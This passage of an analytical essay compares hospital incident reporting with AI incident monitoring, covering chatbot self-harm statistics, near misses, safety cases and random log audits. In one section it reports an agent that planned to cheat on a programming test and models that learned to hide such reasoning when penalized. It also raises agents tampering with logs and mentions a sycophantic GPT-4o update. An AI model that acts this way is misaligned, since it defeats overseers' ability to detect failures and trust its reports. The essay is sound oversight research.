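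### Counting one harm five ways

The prediction about disputed trends has the best evidence so far. In *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) tried to find out whether chatbots in the United States were responding better or worse to people who talked about suicide or self-harm. They wanted to separate how dangerous the chatbots were from how much people used them.

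| Measure | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching entries in the AI Incident Database | 2 | 12 | 6 times |
| Matching entries in the OECD's monitor | 8 | 77 | almost 10 times |
| Individual cases in the OECD's monitor, without duplicates and general stories | 1 | 3 | 3 times |
| Estimated conversations in which a chatbot responded badly | 2.4 million | 4 million | 1.7 times |
| Estimated conversations about suicide or self-harm | 4 million | 12 million | 3 times |

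The last two rows suggest that the share of these conversations that went badly fell from about 60 to 33 percent, while the number that went badly grew by 1.6 million. A regulator that knew only one of these facts could easily draw the wrong conclusion, and a newspaper could use the first two rows to report a sharp rise in harm.

The table does not show that the apparent improvement comes entirely from OpenAI's ratings of its own models on conversations chosen to be difficult. The researchers applied these ratings to every company's chatbots. They estimated the number of conversations by multiplying the estimated number of American chatbot users by 0.15 percent, the share of ChatGPT's weekly users whose messages, according to OpenAI, showed explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. They then multiplied the result by the share of undesired responses in OpenAI's tests to estimate how many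 conversations went badly. When they divided the second estimate by the first, the number of users cancelled out, leaving only the share from OpenAI's tests.

Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge much of this uncertainty. Using a model, they estimated a 59 percent chance that the risk per conversation had fallen while use grew, a 10 percent chance that both had risen, and a 32 percent chance that the trend could not be determined from the data. They could not classify the trends in cyberattacks or deepfake scams, partly because attackers do not disclose failed attempts, whereas hospitals know how many patients they admit.

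### Where AI has the advantage

A hospital's trigger-tool team reads 20 charts a month. An AI developer can record everything its agents do and search all of it with software, so it could find failures that nobody thought to report. But some of the evidence belongs to the businesses that build products on a model. Sidhu and colleagues add that when several agents work together, an investigator may not be able to trace who did what from their records.

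Safety advice for American hospitals has to reach about 6,000 institutions, while the most capable AI models are controlled by a handful of companies, few enough for a regulator to know them all. Harm from those models can still happen anywhere. Wei and Heim compare the problem to pesticides, where farm workers, poison centres, doctors and several government agencies each see part of the damage.

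Fixes can also spread much faster in AI than in hospitals. A hospital that limits its morphine pumps protects only its own patients, but a developer that corrects a model on its own servers corrects it for every user at once. This does not work for models people have already downloaded. A bad update spreads just as fast, as OpenAI's overly flattering version of GPT-4o did in 2025.

### Where hospitals have the advantage

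Hospitals could spend years learning to use chlorhexidine properly because the human body stays the same, and the antiseptic prevents infections for the same reasons it did in 2006. AI models change within months. Mengesha and colleagues read OpenAI's tests as showing that the share of undesired responses to difficult conversations about self-harm was about 60 percent until July 2025, then fell to 20 percent by September and 8 percent by the end of the year. That is good news, but a careful study of the July model would have been out of date by October. Investigators may be unable to reproduce a failure once the developer has replaced the model.

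Frightened nurses sometimes keep quiet about a mistake, but a blood test can still detect an infection. An AI agent might try to avoid detection. Ezell and colleagues cite an OpenAI study in which an agent's written reasoning revealed a plan to cheat on a programming test. When researchers penalized models heavily for such reasoning, the models could learn to hide what they were doing. Punishing nurses who file reports similarly reduces the reports but not the errors. A manager can still learn about those errors from patients' charts, whereas a capable agent could also tamper with its logs.

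Hospital harm also tends to stay where it started. The Veterans Affairs software that lost 11,000 orders was an exception, but even it affected only one hospital. AI harm can spread further. OpenAI's agents broke into another company, and a flaw in a popular model could harm people in many countries on the same day.

### When one failure is too many

Reactive learning starts with a failure, so it cannot prevent the first one. Suppose an AI system has a 10 percent chance of a particular failure each year for 20 years. Without learning, the expected number of failures is two. If the developer fixes the cause perfectly after the first failure, the expected number drops to 0.88. But the chance of at least one failure is 88 percent either way.

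Preventing more than half of the failures is a great success when the failure is a morphine overdose that naloxone can reverse, but a fix made after an engineered epidemic comes too late. Fixes can also be slow. *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) offers American nuclear regulation as a model and cites the 1975 fire at the Browns Ferry power plant. The regulator began a research programme after the fire and issued new fire safety rules in 1980.

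Supporters of incident reporting can reply that a disaster usually has milder failures of the same kind, and that people can learn from these near misses without suffering the damage. This is the best argument for reporting near misses in AI. But even if nine in ten failures of some kind are near misses, and the irreversible tenth has the same cause, the argument's strength depends on how often a near miss leads to a fix.

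1. If every near miss led to a fix that worked, the disaster would come before the fix 10 percent of the time.
2. If half of them did, it would come first 18 percent of the time.
3. American hospitals changed something after about 8 in every 100 harms. At that rate, each new failure has a 10 percent chance of being the disaster and a 7.2 percent chance of leading to a fix, so the disaster would come first 58 percent of the time, even if every change worked.

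The example is simplified, and AI developers may respond to near misses much more often than hospitals did. They may also misinterpret near misses, as NASA did before the Challenger disaster. Some disasters may not be preceded by any near miss with the same cause.

Tests can produce failures on purpose, as the simulated drug orders do for hospitals. But they find only what their designers thought to look for, and the attack on Hugging Face shows that a test can itself cause an incident. Some writers therefore want developers to make the case for safety before anything goes wrong. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) discusses the safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for its use. The developer keeps it up to date from the start of development until the system goes out of service. Britain introduced safety cases for nuclear power in 1965. *The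 Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) finds that researchers who look to nuclear power recommend setting acceptable levels of risk in advance as well as investigating near misses. Hospital safety programmes after 1999 mostly neither used safety cases nor set acceptable levels of risk in advance, so their record cannot show whether safety cases work.

### What to borrow from other fields

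*Preventing Repeated Real World AI Failures by Cataloging Incidents* (McGregor, 2020) argues that AI companies repeat each other's mistakes because they have no collective memory of them. England's hospitals had a shared record of millions of reports and still repeated many of their mistakes. The useful proposals for AI are therefore those that address what happens before and after someone files a report.

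Several proposals for AI incident reporting resemble the Institute of Medicine's 1999 plan. Gailmard, Spence and colleagues, in *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns*, would require reports only of severe, narrowly defined events and leave the rest voluntary, because broad rules could swamp the system with poor reports. Wei and Heim recommend one system for learning and another to hold companies responsible. Separating them makes sense, and aviation's experience supports it. But in the hospital audits, staff missed harms mainly because they did not recognize them, and making reports confidential would not fix that. The managers who answered the auditors may, however, have underestimated their staff's fear of reporting.

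Wei and Heim also want reports from more kinds of people. They cite an emergency department where staff identified most new incidents, but patients, families and risk managers found others. The British trial that collected reports from patients on 33 wards found no significant improvement in safety, which is a reason for modest expectations.

Independent investigators are another popular proposal. *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, recommends a safety board to find the root causes of major AI incidents. *Robot Accident Investigation* (2020) stresses that aviation keeps investigation separate from assigning blame. The hospital evidence supports independent investigation indirectly. Hospitals that investigated themselves mostly recommended weak fixes, but nobody has shown that England's independent investigators made patients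 safer. Orders to change an object have worked best in hospitals, so an AI investigator would probably achieve more alongside a regulator that can give such orders.

Shared definitions have stronger support. CSET points to health care's fragmented reporting as a warning, and CDC's definition of a central-line infection made the Michigan project possible. That definition covered one harm, which hospitals could count and divide by catheter-days. Mengesha and colleagues' template for AI has the same form, counting how many members of a group exposed in a certain way suffer a particular harm in a given period. A single definition of "AI incident" would have the same weakness as the overall adverse event rate.

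### Case reviews for clinical AI

A 2026 proposal would apply a hospital tradition directly to AI. At morbidity and mortality conferences, surgeons go through deaths and complications case by case, without blame, to decide what to change. Mui, Sittig and colleagues (2026), in *AI Morbidity and Mortality*, want hospitals to do the same when an AI tool contributes to an error or near miss. Staff would record what they asked the tool, what it answered and what a safe answer would have been. Investigators would add the model's version and its logs where they can get them. A group of clinicians, pharmacists and computing specialists would then classify the case in four steps, as in this example about methotrexate, a drug that many patients take once a week and that can kill if taken daily:

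- **Trigger:** the patient's records are incomplete, and a pill bottle from elsewhere says to take the drug every day.
- **Mechanism:** the AI tool trusts the bottle and misses the danger.
- **Clinical pathway:** it recommends a refill that could seriously harm the patient.
- **Corrective action:** the hospital adds a software check on how often patients take methotrexate, and a pharmacist reviews high-risk refills.

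The corrective action is strong by the standards of root cause analysis, and the paper's other four cases also include automatic checks. But the cases are illustrations, so no hospital had to pay for the changes or make them work. Two reviewers agreed on all 20 classifications, but this is weak evidence of reliability because there were only five cases and the reviewers' initials match those of two of the paper's authors. Trigger-tool reviewers working on real charts agreed only moderately.

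Two features of the proposal address known weaknesses in hospitals. Hospitals have often left their own recommendations unfinished, and the proposal requires every review to name a person responsible for the fix and set a deadline. It also requires reviewers to treat a missing log as a problem to fix. The proposal still depends on someone noticing the failure, and it leaves out patients who consult a chatbot on their own, as many people now do.

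### Random checks of the logs

The hospital evidence most strongly supports looking for failures without waiting for a report. Ezell and colleagues want developers to keep logs and give them to investigators who ask about an incident. That helps explain known incidents, but a random audit would also show how many the company had missed. Auditors could compare their findings with the company's reports to calculate the share of incidents it had reported, as the Inspector General did for hospitals.

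If one agent session in 10,000 goes seriously wrong, a random sample of 1,000 sessions has about a 90 percent chance of containing no such failures. Auditors would therefore need software to flag suspicious sessions, much as triggers guide nurses to the right part of a chart. They would also need to read some unflagged sessions to learn what the software misses. The logs contain private conversations, and Sidhu and colleagues warn that removing names does not always hide users' identities, so the auditors would need strict limits on what they could copy or keep.
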